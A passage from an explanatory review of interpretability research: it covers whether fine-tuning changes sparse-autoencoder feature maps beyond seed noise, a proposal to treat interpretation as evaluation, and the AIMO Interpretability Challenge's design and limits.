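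They mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, which they trained to call software functions. They used sparse autoencoders to map which features in a middle layer tended to be active together with which features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest links in each map. The distance between two maps is the fraction of all their links that appear in only one of them. If two maps share 9,700 links, each has 300 that the other lacks, so their distance is 600/10,300 = 0.058.

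The comparison covered three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers to imitate, DPO shows it pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the number of runs that were farther from the original model than any two reruns were from each other.

| Method | Distance between reruns | Distance from original | Runs beyond all rerun distances |
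|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Even with supervised fine-tuning, the distance between two runs that differed only in their seed was more than half the distance from either run to the original model. Someone who compared the original with a single fine-tuned model could easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the data. But fine-tuning clearly changed the model more than the seed did, and the result also held in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

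For GRPO, the maps did not separate the effect of training from run-to-run noise. Training had improved the model's accuracy on its task, so the model had changed in some way. Chen and colleagues rightly treat the result as a failure to detect that change, since all the runs might share a change no larger than the differences between them.

A small number of reruns also limits the strength of the evidence. If fine-tuning changed the map no more than a new seed does, the original would be like one more run. With k fine-tuned models, each of the k + 1 models would then be equally likely to be the odd one out. The chance that the original is farther from every fine-tuned model than any two of them are from each other is therefore at most 1/(k + 1). With four runs, this limit is 1/5, however large the distance. Chen and colleagues later did 20 runs of supervised fine-tuning, all of which passed,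 which lowers the limit to 1/21. They caution that the original isn't literally like another run, because every run starts from it.

The same arithmetic applies to the test with random networks, but making 100 random networks requires no training. Researchers can afford to fine-tune a small model 20 times, but they usually can't afford to pretrain a frontier model more than once. This kind of evidence may therefore remain impractical to collect for claims about what pretraining does to the largest models.

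Chen and colleagues withdrew one of their findings because of numerical noise. They had built some maps on one type of GPU and some on another. After 12, 29 and 60 steps of DPO, 0, 2 and 4 of the four runs were beyond all the rerun distances, which suggested that the effect grew with training. They then found that rebuilding a map on another type of GPU could move it about as far as changing the seed. When they rebuilt all the maps on one type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the trend was gone.

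In a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a few features account for a large share of the total strength of the links. Reinforcement learning did not create this concentration, since the top 1% of active features in the later layer of the original model already received 42.7% of the total strength.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes in the map reflected a change in how the model works. Disrupting the features unique to the fine-tuned model's map affected that model's output 12 times as much, on average, as disrupting comparable random features. But in two of three versions of the test, these features mattered relatively less in the fine-tuned model than in the original, the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning had built a new mechanism from them. The third version failed a quality check. The researchers therefore claim only that fine-tuning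 reliably changes which features are active together, not that it changes the mechanism.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Developers usually evaluate a model by its answers to test questions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanations of a model's internal workings could also serve as evaluations if they meet three standards. An explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong. It must also be reproducible and predict something its authors have not yet observed.

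Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for "doctor". Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that researchers find a unit that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine form. The unit could stand for "doctor", meaning the model infers gender from a person's job, or it could stand for "male". Both readings fit sentences like those in the training data, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. If the researchers commit to one reading first, they can use such a sentence to check whether it is wrong.

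Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and the study of attention patterns as meeting none of the standards. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the one for attention seems too harsh given the success of Li and colleagues' forecasts. Reproducibility is not enough by itself, because a probe can give the same misleading result every time.

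Štefánik and colleagues proposed the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a public competition that tests whether a model's behaviour can be predicted. Each entry is a program that forecasts whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after a given type of change. The forecast counts as correct if it matches what the model does on most of the altered versions.

Mathematicians produce the altered versions by turning each problem into a template. One template describes a triangle but leaves the lengths of its sides open, and a short program calculates the correct answer for any suitable lengths. The organisers can therefore generate as many versions as they need and grade the answers automatically. They plan to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models. Thirty problems remain hidden for the final test, which gives about 240 combinations of problem and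 model.

The design includes several of the six tests. Entrants may use the weights, internal values and token probabilities, and their programs run without internet access for up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs. Because the problems are hidden, entrants can't fit their methods to the results. The organisers also provide simple baselines. But entrants don't have to intervene on a proposed cause, so a program could win without explaining how any model works. Comparing the best entry that uses internal values with the best one that doesn't would therefore be more informative than the winning score.

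Other design choices will limit what can be concluded from the scores. The organisers leave out cases where a model succeeds only some of the time, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. An hour on eight GPUs is probably enough to run many of the models repeatedly, so a good score would not show that failures can be predicted with little compute. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way if the 240 test cases were independent, but they come from only 30 problems, so the true margin may be larger.

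There are no final results yet. The website of Štefánik and colleagues lists 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December.
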